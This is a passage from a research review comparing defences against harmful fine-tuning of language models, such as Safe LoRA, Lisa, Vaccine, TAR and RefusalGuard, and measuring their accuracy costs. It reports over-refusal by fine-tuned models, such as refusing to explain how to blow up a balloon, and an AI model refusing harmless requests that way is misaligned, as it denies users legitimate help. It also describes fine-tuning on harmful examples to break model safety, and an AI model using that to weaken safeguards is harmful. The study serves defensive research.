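| BoolQ | Llama-1B | 42.12 / 9.39 | 87.31 / 17.14 | 86.56 / 17.12 | 85.25 / 12.76 |
| BoolQ | Llama-8B | 72.00 / 5.11 | 90.81 / 7.78 | 90.69 / 10.02 | 90.44 / 7.11 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-4B | 87.19 / 27.01 | 90.06 / 5.18 | 89.94 / 5.21 | 88.00 / 4.52 |
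| BoolQ | Qwen-8B | 87.25 / 6.80 | 91.31 / 7.10 | 90.94 / 8.16 | 90.31 / 6.49 |

The fairest comparison is between plain LoRA and the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint, because both were chosen for accuracy. Safe LoRA lowered accuracy in 11 of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it in four. On average, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for the Llama models and rose by 1.3 points for the Qwen models.

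The safest checkpoints scored 3.9 points lower than plain LoRA on average, but projection may not have caused all of that loss. The safest plain LoRA checkpoint might also have been less accurate than the best one, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not report its results. They also give no similarity threshold, so it is unclear how many layers they projected.

The choice of Safe LoRA checkpoint greatly affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K. The model solved 903 of the 1,319 test problems after plain fine-tuning, 894 with the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint and 656 with the safest one, so the two checkpoints kept about 97% and 17% of the gain from fine-tuning. On 1,840 harmful prompts, the model gave about 128 harmful replies after plain fine-tuning, about 59 with the most accurate checkpoint and 46 with the safest. The most accurate checkpoint therefore prevented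 more than half of the harmful replies while solving nine fewer problems than plain fine-tuning. The safest checkpoint prevented about a dozen more harmful replies than the most accurate one but solved 238 fewer problems.

Science10k provides the clearest evidence of a real loss. The smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 55.40% to 47.40% even with the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint, so a poor choice of checkpoint cannot explain the drop. The difference is 120 of the test's 1,500 questions, which is too large to be chance. The larger Llama model lost 4.1 points in the same comparison, and its harmful-response rate rose from 3.62% to 6.72%.

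Safe LoRA changed scores more on tasks with longer answers. In the comparison of most accurate checkpoints, no score changed by much more than a point on ARC and BoolQ, where the desired answer is a letter or a single word. On Science10k and GSM8K, which train the model on worked reasoning of about 300 tokens, the changes ranged from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 6.3. Testing only on short answers would have suggested that Safe LoRA barely lowers performance.

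### Why the Qwen results differ

On GSM8K, Safe LoRA raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 72.78% to 79.08% and the larger one's from 76.80% to 81.58%, and both models also became safer. Possibly, these models could already do much of the arithmetic, and fine-tuning on short solutions taught them the answer format but disrupted their own way of reasoning. Weakening the update might keep the format and undo some of the disruption. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they note that differences in response format may have made some models look less accurate than they were.

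On Science10k, the larger Qwen model was less accurate and less safe with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA. Its most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint lost 1.8 points of accuracy, and its harmful-response rate rose from 5.71% to 9.74%. The safest checkpoint lost almost ten points of accuracy, and its harmful-response rate of 6.57% was still higher than plain LoRA's, though that difference is only about 16 prompts and may be due to chance. The apparent safety gains for both Qwen models on ARC are also uncertain, because after plain fine-tuning the models gave one-letter replies to safety questions, and the judge often marked those replies as unsafe.

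Two other groups tested Safe LoRA on an older model, Qwen-2-7B, and got conflicting results on GSM8K. Djuhera and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 70.13% to 74.37%. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 50.4%, barely above the 49.0% the model scored before fine-tuning.

The reason may be how much of the update Safe LoRA removed. It probably removed little in the first experiment, since harmful responses fell only from 25.3% to 22.3%. In the second, where the training data included harmful examples, they fell from 30.0% to 10.4%, so Safe LoRA seems to have removed most of what the model had learned, both harmful and useful.

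Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 77.0%. A method that returns a model to its earlier state will appear to help or harm performance depending on whether fine-tuning had lowered or raised it.

### Abilities outside the task

Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, although XSTest, one of their four prompt collections, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They used only its 200 harmful prompts. They also did not measure calibration or test knowledge, coding or writing outside the fine-tuning task. They measured only whether replies were coherent, using a small language model to estimate how predictable the text was.

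Djuhera and colleagues fill part of this gap by testing Safe LoRA on MMLU and on IFEval's checkable instructions. Safe LoRA scored within 0.2 points of plain fine-tuning in all eight combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that it does little damage to general knowledge at the strength they used, at least for the three models that scored well above chance on MMLU. But their Safe LoRA models also lost little task accuracy and often remained much less safe than their SafeMERGE models, so a stronger projection might do more damage.

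The best evidence on over-refusal comes from a general study of projection, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). It projected the updates of two Qwen models at many strengths and measured how often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts. The refusal rate stayed at 3% to 4% for one model and 5% to 6% for the other, and MMLU scores stayed within about a point. Projection therefore does not seem to make models refuse more in general. However, the models were fully fine-tuned and had no more than 3 billion parameters, and the projections differed from Safe LoRA's, so the result may not carry over to larger models or other methods.

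### Why projection can remove useful learning

Projection would not lower task performance if safety depended on some directions in the weights and useful learning on others. Ponkshe and colleagues tested for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked its directions by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the highest-ranked directions. As a control, they kept the part that lay in the same number of randomly chosen directions.

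The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy is the fraction of GSM8K problems solved after mathematics training, and harmfulness is a GPT-4o-mini rating from 1 to 5 after harmful training. The aligned model scored 0.20 for accuracy and 1.74 for harmfulness, and the fully fine-tuned models scored 0.30 and 3.41.

| Share of directions kept | Accuracy, alignment directions | Accuracy, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
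|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 | 2.63 |

Harmful training had more effect when confined to the alignment directions than when confined to random ones, whereas it should have had less if the alignment directions were safe. With half of the directions kept, the alignment directions preserved about 52% of the increase in harmfulness and the random ones about 21%, while the gain in accuracy was similar. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the alignment directions has a large effect on the model's behaviour, whether good or bad.

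They also tried the reverse, removing the alignment directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. So the alignment directions contained much of what the model had learned about mathematics, but only about as much of the harmful behavior as random directions did.

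Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether some other set of directions is specific to safety by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite ways, so one would expect them to share such a set if it existed. But the largest overlap was between useful and harmful training. Because the difference between aligned and unaligned weights reflects much more than safety, they repeated the experiments with models they had trained only on safe replies, and again found no separate safety directions.

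This explains how Safe LoRA can remove useful learning but does not predict how much it will remove in a particular case. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly projected all layers at once, whereas Safe LoRA changes only those that fail its similarity test. They also projected about ten layers of one model individually, and none of these projections separated safety from mathematics.

### Evidence for separable directions

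Yang and colleagues come closest to answering this question directly. They moved the weights of three models in different directions and measured how far they could go before safety broke down. They could go 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful training with Llama-2, 44 times as far with Qwen-2 and 67 times as far with Gemma-2. During fine-tuning, penalizing movement away from the alignment direction reduced harmful responses, but penalizing movement along it did not.

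These results are good evidence that some directions are more dangerous than others, but they do not show that useful learning avoids the dangerous ones. Accuracy was stable for λ up to 10 but fell at higher values, so a strict enough penalty did block something the task needed. Yang and colleagues also point out that harmful updates are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, compared with 0.008 for random directions. Both values are close to zero, and the comparison does not include useful updates. To support separability, it would have to show that useful updates lie much closer to the alignment direction.

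Still, AsFT loses less accuracy than Safe LoRA in their tests. On AGNews, a task of sorting news articles by topic, accuracy across four models averaged 88.30% with plain fine-tuning, 87.78% with AsFT and 84.80% with Safe LoRA. Compared with plain fine-tuning, AsFT lost 2.4 points on Qwen-2 and 1.7 on Gemma-2, but a gain of 2.0 points on Llama-3 offset about half of those losses in the average.

Even if safety and useful learning overlap, AsFT's advantage may come from applying its constraint during training rather than afterward. For example, a model might be able to perform a task once two weight changes, x and y, add up to 1. Plain training might settle on x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. If a method then deletes y because it endangers safety, it removes half of the change the task needs. If the method blocks y from the start, training can reach x = 1, which works just as well for the task. Large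 models can usually fit a small dataset in many ways, so a constraint during training can have little effect on task performance even when useful and harmful learning overlap. It greatly reduces performance only when it blocks every good solution.

Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA, which also acts during training, improves accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on commonsense questions and tested it on eight tasks. At rank 32, average accuracy rose from 60.5% with plain LoRA to 62.3% with SaLoRA, and the harmful-response rate fell from 5.8% to 1.4%. The whole gain came from HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 47.6% and plain LoRA scored 31.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on the other seven tasks fell slightly, from 64.7% to 64.4%, and accuracy on one of them, the science question set OpenBookQA, fell by 2.8 points.

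SaLoRA also differs from plain LoRA in its initial LoRA matrices, which Li and colleagues set using examples of the task. When they used the ordinary starting values instead, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA, which they attribute to the fixed safety matrix interfering with training. The constraint therefore lowered performance, but the better starting values hid the loss. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that also starts from the main directions of the weights but has no safety measure, is a fairer baseline. SaLoRA beat it by 1.7 points at rank 16 and 0.4 at rank 32, and trailed it by 0.2 at rank 64.

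GuardSpace combines null-space projection with a special initialization, and Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the two. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with some harmful examples in the data. With the special initialization alone, accuracy was 28.6% and the harmful-response rate was 52.0%. Adding the projection lowered accuracy to 28.0% and the harmful-response rate to 3.6%. With an ordinary initialization, the projection raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.2%. The projection itself therefore did little or no harm to accuracy in this experiment, although a model that solves only about a quarter of the problems has little mathematical skill to lose. On Qwen-2-7B, the complete method scored one point below plain LoRA.

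The comparisons that favour AsFT and GuardSpace over Safe LoRA warrant some caution. Each group ran or reported Safe LoRA as a baseline for its own method, so it had less reason to look for Safe LoRA's best threshold. The groups' results are also not independent, since Zhang and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 under plain LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT are identical to Yang and colleagues'.

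## How much general ability do regularized and hardened models lose?

The losses range from a point or two to nearly all the ability that a standard knowledge test can measure. Stronger penalties during fine-tuning cause larger losses, and the losses are largest on harder tasks. Hardening a model before release can do much more damage, which researchers miss if they test the model only after training it on a customer's task.

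### Adding a penalty to the training objective

AsFT's penalty on certain weight changes is one example of regularization, which has this general form:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero when the model matches the aligned model in whatever respect the method protects, and it grows as the two differ more. Setting λ to zero gives plain fine-tuning, while a very large λ allows almost no change in the protected respect.

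Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is 0 in the aligned model, and the task is best performed at w = 1. If the task loss is (w − 1)² and the penalty is λw², the total loss is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ). The weight moves 91% of the way to its best value when λ is 0.1, 50% when λ is 1, and 10% when λ is 9. The penalty limits the change whether or not it is dangerous, so the methods differ mainly in how they try to make the penalty large for dangerous changes and small for useful ones.

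Simple penalties do a poor job of preserving both safety and accuracy. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tested two of them on Llama-2-7B in *Vaccine*. The first used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It lowered average accuracy on SST2 from 94.4% to about 85.3% without reducing harmful responses. The second was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that penalizes changes more heavily in weights that mattered for earlier training. On GSM8K, it lowered the harmful-response rate from 68.4% to 51.4%, but accuracy fell from 23.4% to 5.8%.

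Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of EWC on models they had already hardened with Vaccine. At 10⁶, the penalty had almost no effect. The strongest penalty, 10¹², preserved safety mostly by preventing the model from learning the tasks. SST2 accuracy fell from 93.8% to 54.4% and GSM8K accuracy from 20.2% to 6.2%, while the harmful-response rate was about 43%, close to the 43.8% measured before any task training.

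### Lisa's penalty on drift

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, use a penalty whose reference point moves. By default, Lisa trains for 100 steps on safety examples, then for 900 steps on task data, and repeats the cycle. In each turn it minimizes

loss on the current data + (ρ/2)‖w − w_last‖²

where w_last is the set of weights at the end of the previous turn. The second part, called the proximal term, discourages large movements within a turn. Because w_last changes at every switch, the model can still travel a long way over many turns.

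Huang and colleagues ran each of the two components alone on SST2 to separate their effects. The table gives averages over five training sets with different shares of harmful data.

| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.32 | 48.28 |
| Alternating turns only | 95.18 | 46.12 |
| Proximal term only | 87.02 | 32.46 |
| Lisa (both) | 94.75 | 39.58 |

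The proximal term provides most of the protection and, on its own, lowers accuracy by about eight points. Adding the safety turns recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, probably because each switch moves the reference point, but it removes almost half of the protection.

The performance loss from the proximal term depends heavily on the task. The term lowers the score on film reviews by eight points, but on GSM8K it prevented the model from learning any measurable mathematics. With the proximal term alone, the model solved 4.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 4.3% with no task training.

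The complete method does better, though its effect on GSM8K varies by model. Accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 6.6% to 2.4% for OPT-2.7B, but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B. The average fell by only 1.6 points because Mistral's gain offset nearly half of the other two models' losses. However, Mistral lost 4.3 points on AlpacaEval.

Lisa's collapse on small datasets may not be general. With 1,000 SST2 examples, Lisa scored 33.72% in the Antidote experiments but 91.28% in the original Lisa experiments, where it was about four points below plain fine-tuning. Something other than the amount of data must explain most of the difference, perhaps the learning rate or the strength of the penalty.

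### Penalizing changes to the first tokens

Lisa penalizes movement in all the trained weights. Since refusals depend so much on how a reply begins, one could instead penalize changes in the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed this approach, which Huang and colleagues call Constrain-SFT. It keeps the fine-tuned model's opening tokens close, in KL divergence, to those of the aligned model. In general form:

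penalty = Σₜ βₜ × (KL divergence between the two models' predictions for token t)

The weight βₜ is large for the first few tokens and small afterwards.

Constrain-SFT should cause larger losses on tasks with short answers, because its penalty is weaker later in the answer. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can open with the same words as before and still contain better reasoning later. In a sentiment classifier, the first token may be the whole answer, so the penalty applies to exactly what the model has to learn. Safe LoRA showed the opposite pattern, with its largest losses on tasks with long answers. The Lisa experiments did not include Constrain-SFT, so they do not test this prediction.

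### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalize changes to the internal signals involved in refusal. They freeze the aligned model and train small edits to its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Before training, they find a few directions in these hidden states that are associated with refusal and build a matrix P that projects onto them. If an edit changes a hidden state from h to h̃, the objective is

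task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

RefusalGuard does not penalize edits at right angles to the refusal directions. Unlike SaLoRA, which blocks safety-related directions completely, it lets training use them if task performance improves enough to outweigh the penalty.

Asif and Amiri trained five models on ten harmful examples, then tested general ability on GSM8K, ARC's science questions, and OpenOrca's general instructions. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA and two other safety methods that act on hidden states. Circuit breakers redirect the signals that lead to harmful replies, and RepBend pushes the signals for safe and unsafe behaviour further apart. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including harmful-response rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

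| Method | GSM8K | OpenOrca | ARC | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76.0 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 73.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 23.0 |
| RepBend | 70.5 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 |
| RefusalGuard | 67.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 | 0.9 |

Safer methods were less accurate on all three tests. RefusalGuard was the least accurate method in all 15 combinations of model and test. On average it scored 7.4 points below LoRA, and on GSM8K the gap was at least nine points for every model. Models don't learn mathematics or science from ten harmful examples, so these differences are mostly in abilities the models already had.

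Asif and Amiri describe the remaining performance as competitive and argue that the loss is a controlled trade-off rather than catastrophic forgetting, which would have caused a near-complete collapse. The scores support that distinction, but a model can lose a useful amount of ability without collapsing. Their comparison also leaves out the aligned model's scores, so it does not show how much each method lowered them.

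After training on harmless data, the gap was smaller. RefusalGuard scored 1.7 points below LoRA on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.7 points below it with Gemma-2-2B. With the Llama model, RefusalGuard also scored 1.7 points lower on medical questions and 2.3 points lower on OpenOrca. Its harmful-response rates on AdvBench were 5% or less, compared with 35% to 42% for LoRA. Training on harmless data is more relevant to an ordinary customer, but Asif and Amiri tested usefulness in this setting only on the task each model had just learned. The larger losses appeared when the tests covered abilities outside the training data.

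The penalty may not cause the whole gap, because LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits hidden states. A closer comparison keeps the hidden-state edits and varies the penalty weight, λ. On the Llama model, a general usefulness score fell from 78.1% with no penalty to 77.2% at a λ of 0.1 and 74.9% at 0.5, while the harmful-response rate fell from 41% to 12% and then 7%. The penalty therefore lowers this usefulness score by about one to three points. The conditions evidently differed from those in the main comparison, since the unprotected model was much safer here.

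The accuracy figures warrant some caution. Asif and Amiri describe exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet on GSM8K every method and model scores higher on exact match than on accuracy, so one of the two measures must work differently from its description.

### Hardening a model before release

Hardening methods change the aligned model before any customer fine-tunes it. Huang and colleagues based Vaccine on the observation that harmful training shifts a model's internal signals even for the prompts used in its safety training. Vaccine prepares the model for such shifts by solving

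min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of safety loss(w, ε)

Here ε is a disturbance added to the signals in every layer, and ρ limits its size. Each training step has two passes. The first finds the disturbance that most increases the loss on safety examples, and the second applies it while updating the weights, so the model learns to give the safe reply despite the disturbance.

T-Vaccine, the method in *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), disturbs and trains only some layers, eight per step by default. It is more likely to pick a layer if harmful examples produce a large gradient there, meaning that small changes in that layer's signals strongly affect the loss on those examples. Liu and colleagues had found that disturbing the last layers of Llama-2-7B made Vaccine less effective.

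Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, applies regularization at this earlier stage:

total loss = safety loss(w) + λ × [harmful loss(w) − harmful loss(w′)]

The harmful loss is low when the model readily produces harmful answers, and w′ denotes the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The term in brackets measures how much the model would learn from that step, so minimizing it makes harmful behaviour harder to learn.

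TAR extends the simulation by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps in each round, 64 in the original version. It then updates the original weights so that the altered copy would still be safe. CTRL instead rewrites training answers into text that is more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable.

When hardening removes an ability, every customer who builds on the model loses it, including those whose data would have caused no safety problem.

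### What the developers measured

Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine lowers task accuracy by at most 1.8 points. They later used it as a comparison method in the Lisa experiments and got very different results on another model. The table shows accuracy after task training that included some harmful examples.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, Vaccine |
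|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.80 | 93.00 | 93.92 | 81.77 |
| AGNews | 89.20 | 89.20 | 91.90 | 85.70 |
| GSM8K | 23.40 | 22.40 | 24.30 | 8.90 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.14 | 44.23 | 45.63 | 10.68 |

The average loss was less than half a point for Llama-2 but 17 points for Mistral. On AlpacaEval, Mistral lost more than three quarters of its score even though it had just been trained on that task. The disturbance may have been too strong for Mistral. Increasing its strength, ρ, from 0.01 to 10 also lowered Llama-2's SST2 accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. The original claim of a negligible loss does not hold for every model.

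T-Vaccine's reported accuracy loss also depends on the task. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.4% on SST2, from 89.2% to 86.8% on AGNews and from 17.6% to 14.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the hardened model gave about a fifth fewer correct answers, while its harmful-response rate fell from 69.7% to 18.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested TAR, which scored 14.6% on GSM8K, and RepNoise, another hardening method, which scored 12.8%.

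Huang and colleagues report that Booster maintains performance on customers' tasks. Like the other figures here, their claim is about models after task training.

### What hardened models can do before fine-tuning

*TamperBench* gives all the hardened models the same test, MMLU-Pro, before anyone fine-tunes them further. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. The first two rows below are for hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the methods' developers released. CRL, the method in the first row, trains the model to give harmful prompts similar internal signals, so that it cannot produce detailed answers to them. For the last two rows, the TamperBench team hardened both Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, mostly with the original papers' settings.

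| Method | MMLU-Pro, undefended | MMLU-Pro, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | about 45 | about 45 |
| TAR | about 45 | 18 |
| CTRL | 38–46 | 7–9 |
| T-Vaccine | 38–46 | 7–9 |

Hardening doesn't have to be this costly. Besides CRL, three other released models, including one with circuit breakers, scored at least 40%.

Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The undefended Llama model scores 35 points above that, and TAR only 8. TAR's score somewhat understates its knowledge, because in 22% of replies the model wrote out an option instead of giving the requested letter, and the automatic marker counted those replies as wrong. The main text of *TamperBench* attributes 8 of the 27 lost points to this problem. When a language model marked the answers by content, the score rose from 18% to 24%, which suggests the problem accounts for 6 points. Either way, about 20 points of the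 loss come from wrong answers. TAR's developers had also reported a drop on the original MMLU, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

CTRL and T-Vaccine score 7% to 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. On the 560 questions used, that is about 39 to 50 correct answers, compared with about 56. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because a model that still picked a letter each time should score near 10%. These models often failed to answer at all, so their scores cannot show how much knowledge remains. Failing to give a known answer is still as unhelpful to a user as having forgotten it.

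The CTRL model kept repeating the reasoning and answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Without those examples it scored 8%, and it sometimes repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options. About a fifth of its answers contained phrases such as "Rewritten response", left over from the instructions used to rewrite its training data. But TamperBench found little change in helpfulness on a related Llama model using CTRL's own scoring method, so a developer who relied on that score would have missed this loss of ability.

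The loss seems to come from the data or the training settings, and probably not from CTRL's rewriting procedure. When the team trained the model on the same mixture of data without any rewriting, it copied the worked examples in the same way and scored 3% without them. The team had already cut the training from the original 50 passes over the data to 5, because 50 caused severe forgetting.

The T-Vaccine model usually copied a worked example, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. Without the examples it scored 7%, partly because it refused harmless questions. A plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues train for 20 passes over 2,000 harmful prompts with safe replies and include no ordinary questions that would require the model to stay helpful. *TamperBench* does not compare the method with ordinary training on the same examples, so it is unknown how much of the damage the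 disturbances caused.

When the TamperBench team used the same code to harden Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the model as in T-Vaccine's original test, accuracy was 91.2%, close to the 92.4% that Liu and colleagues had reported. This is not a direct before-and-after comparison, because the models differ, but it shows how a method can do well after task training and leave other models almost unusable before it. The TamperBench team suggests that T-Vaccine may not have been designed for use before fine-tuning. That defence is reasonable if every customer fine-tunes the model for one narrow task, but weak if the developer also offers it as a general assistant.

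### How much of the loss comes from poor settings?

These tests may exaggerate the loss, because settings chosen for an older model may not suit a newer one. TamperBench checked this for Booster and for TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR, by searching over learning rates, amounts of data, lengths of training and other settings. Tuning reduced the loss on MMLU-Pro in five of six combinations of method and model. The loss shrank from 14 points to 8 with Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 13 to 7 with TAR-V on Llama-3-8B.

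The team chose the settings that gave the safest model after a mild form of harmful training, without selecting for usefulness, which makes the improvement more impressive. A search that also rewarded usefulness might find settings that reduce it even less. Some of those settings might do so only because they provide less protection, so a fair search would have to report both usefulness and protection.

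Booster's remaining 8-point loss is still substantial. It equals about 45 of the 560 questions, and nearly a quarter of the undefended model's margin over guessing. The search also leaves the largest losses unexplained, because it did not include CTRL or T-Vaccine, and TAR-V simulates only one step of harmful training, while the original TAR simulates 64. Unsuitable defaults are a weaker explanation for TAR's loss, because its developers trained and released the model that scored 18%.

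## Does adding safety examples make a model refuse harmless requests?

Adding safety examples usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests. The increase is too small to measure in some experiments, while in others the model refuses most of the harmless requests in a test. The result depends mainly on how many refusals the training data contains and whether it also includes harmless requests that look alarming, paired with helpful answers. Task accuracy hardly changes in most of the experiments that measured it, so measuring it is unlikely to reveal the added refusals.

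### How refusals spread

Mixing safety examples into the task data is the simplest protective method because it leaves the training procedure unchanged. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models such as LLaMA to follow instructions and found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred, made the models much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, however, the models refused safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

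Adding safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests because the examples show it what to refuse but not why. Suppose the safety examples are about stealing cars and killing neighbours, and the task data consists of mathematics problems. A model could fit this data equally well by refusing requests for harmful help or by refusing anything that contains "steal" or "kill". In the second case, it would refuse to explain how a baseball player steals second base. Paul Röttger and colleagues, who built the test set *XSTest* (2023), call this lexical overfitting. When they asked one version of Llama 2 questions such as how to blow up a balloon, it called the questions "not meaningful" and did not answer.

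Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a more general explanation. When a model learns to refuse a prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ also changes, roughly as follows:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when the weight changes that affect the model's output for x also affect its output for x′. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. K was especially high between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that look harmful, and it stayed high throughout training. Teaching a model to refuse a question about "terminating people I don't like" therefore makes it more likely to refuse one about eliminating jobs at a company.

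Three models were trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% early in training. All three models started without safety training. An aligned model already refuses some harmless requests, so its increase could be different.

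### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest's harmless prompts are handwritten, and one asks for Harry Potter's criminal history. Its harmful prompts help show whether a model that rarely refuses the harmless ones can tell the two kinds apart or simply answers everything.

*OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates many more such prompts, about 80,000. It counts a reply as an over-refusal if the model fails to help even though a safe and plausible answer exists. Researchers often use its hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because language models tend to refuse them.

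*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used several language models to generate 16,000 prompts. One model wrote a prompt that looked harmful but wasn't, and a second judged whether it was safe. Several other models then tried to answer it, and the prompt was kept only if at least one of them refused. A final model checked that the prompt was harmless. For the test set of about 1,100 prompts, human reviewers also confirmed that a safe answer was possible.

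Over-refusal rates from different tests are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues found that the same group of models refused an average of 6.2% of OR-Bench prompts, 12.1% of XSTest prompts and 40.5% of FalseReject prompts. Tests built from prompts that models tend to refuse also give higher rates than ordinary use would.

The scoring matters too, because a reply can be partly helpful. If a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods, a model might describe what to watch for but leave out how to defeat a security tag. A judge that can only choose between refusal and compliance has to put this reply in one category or the other. FalseReject has a separate category for it, called safe partial compliance, and defines a useful safety rate for harmless prompts:

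useful safety rate = (full compliance + safe partial compliance) / all harmless prompts

Llama-3.1-405B complied with 56.3% of the FalseReject test prompts, but its useful safety rate, which also counts cautious but useful answers, was 74.6%. So it flatly refused about 25% of the prompts, whereas a two-way score (comply or refuse) would count 44% as refusals. For Mistral-7B, these refusal rates are 0.5% and 18%. Most of the experiments below use two-way judges, so some of the refusals they count may be cautious but useful answers.

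### How much safety data is too much?

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. They compared selecting the safety examples at random with their own method, behavior-aware sampling. One version of this method uses only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. The table shows harmful-response rates on SALAD-Bench, whose prompts include attempts to get around refusals.

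| Safety examples | Relative to task data | Random selection | Behavior-aware selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.73 | 46.94 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.39 | 20.39 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.36 | 11.87 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.70 | 7.79 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.12 | 6.25 |

The first 250 random examples lowered the rate by about 44 points, while the last 500 lowered it by less than two. But Pham and colleagues report that refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose noticeably as they added more safety examples. Adding more than a few hundred examples therefore increases over-refusal while improving safety very little.

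Careful selection modestly reduces the number of safety examples needed. With 150 examples, behavior-aware selection gave as much protection as roughly 200 random ones would have.

Selection may also remove examples that directly teach over-refusal. The collection includes a harmless request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the supplied answer treats it as a plan to commit a robbery. Behavior-aware selection leaves out examples like this. Pham and colleagues found that general helpfulness stayed stable when scored with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, but they did not measure task accuracy.

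In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did measure task accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. To choose the safety examples, their method compares the model's own reply to each harmful prompt with the refusal supplied in the safety data, then picks the prompts where the supplied refusal adds the strongest refusal signal.

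The effect of adding safety examples depended heavily on their source. Llama's average harmful-response rate was 20.2% after plain fine-tuning. Adding random examples from the Aegis collection lowered it to 7.5%, but adding random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, probably because some of that collection's supposedly safe answers comply with harmful requests. With examples selected by DataRx, the rates were 4.3% for Aegis and 13.7% for BeaverTails.

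When Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of safety data, models that gave fewer harmful responses generally refused more XSTest prompts. They tested this only with GSM8K as the task. In some cases, a larger share of Aegis examples made the models less safe.

They conclude that safety data generally changed task accuracy by no more than about 2%. That holds for most tasks, but Mistral did worse on GSM8K than with plain fine-tuning for all 14 combinations of safety collection and selection method, by 2.2 points on average. However, all 14 comparisons use the same plain fine-tuning run, so an unusually good result from that run could explain part of the pattern.

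For both Llama and Qwen, the accuracy figures for DataRx itself are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks with either collection of safety examples. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

### Training on attacks alone

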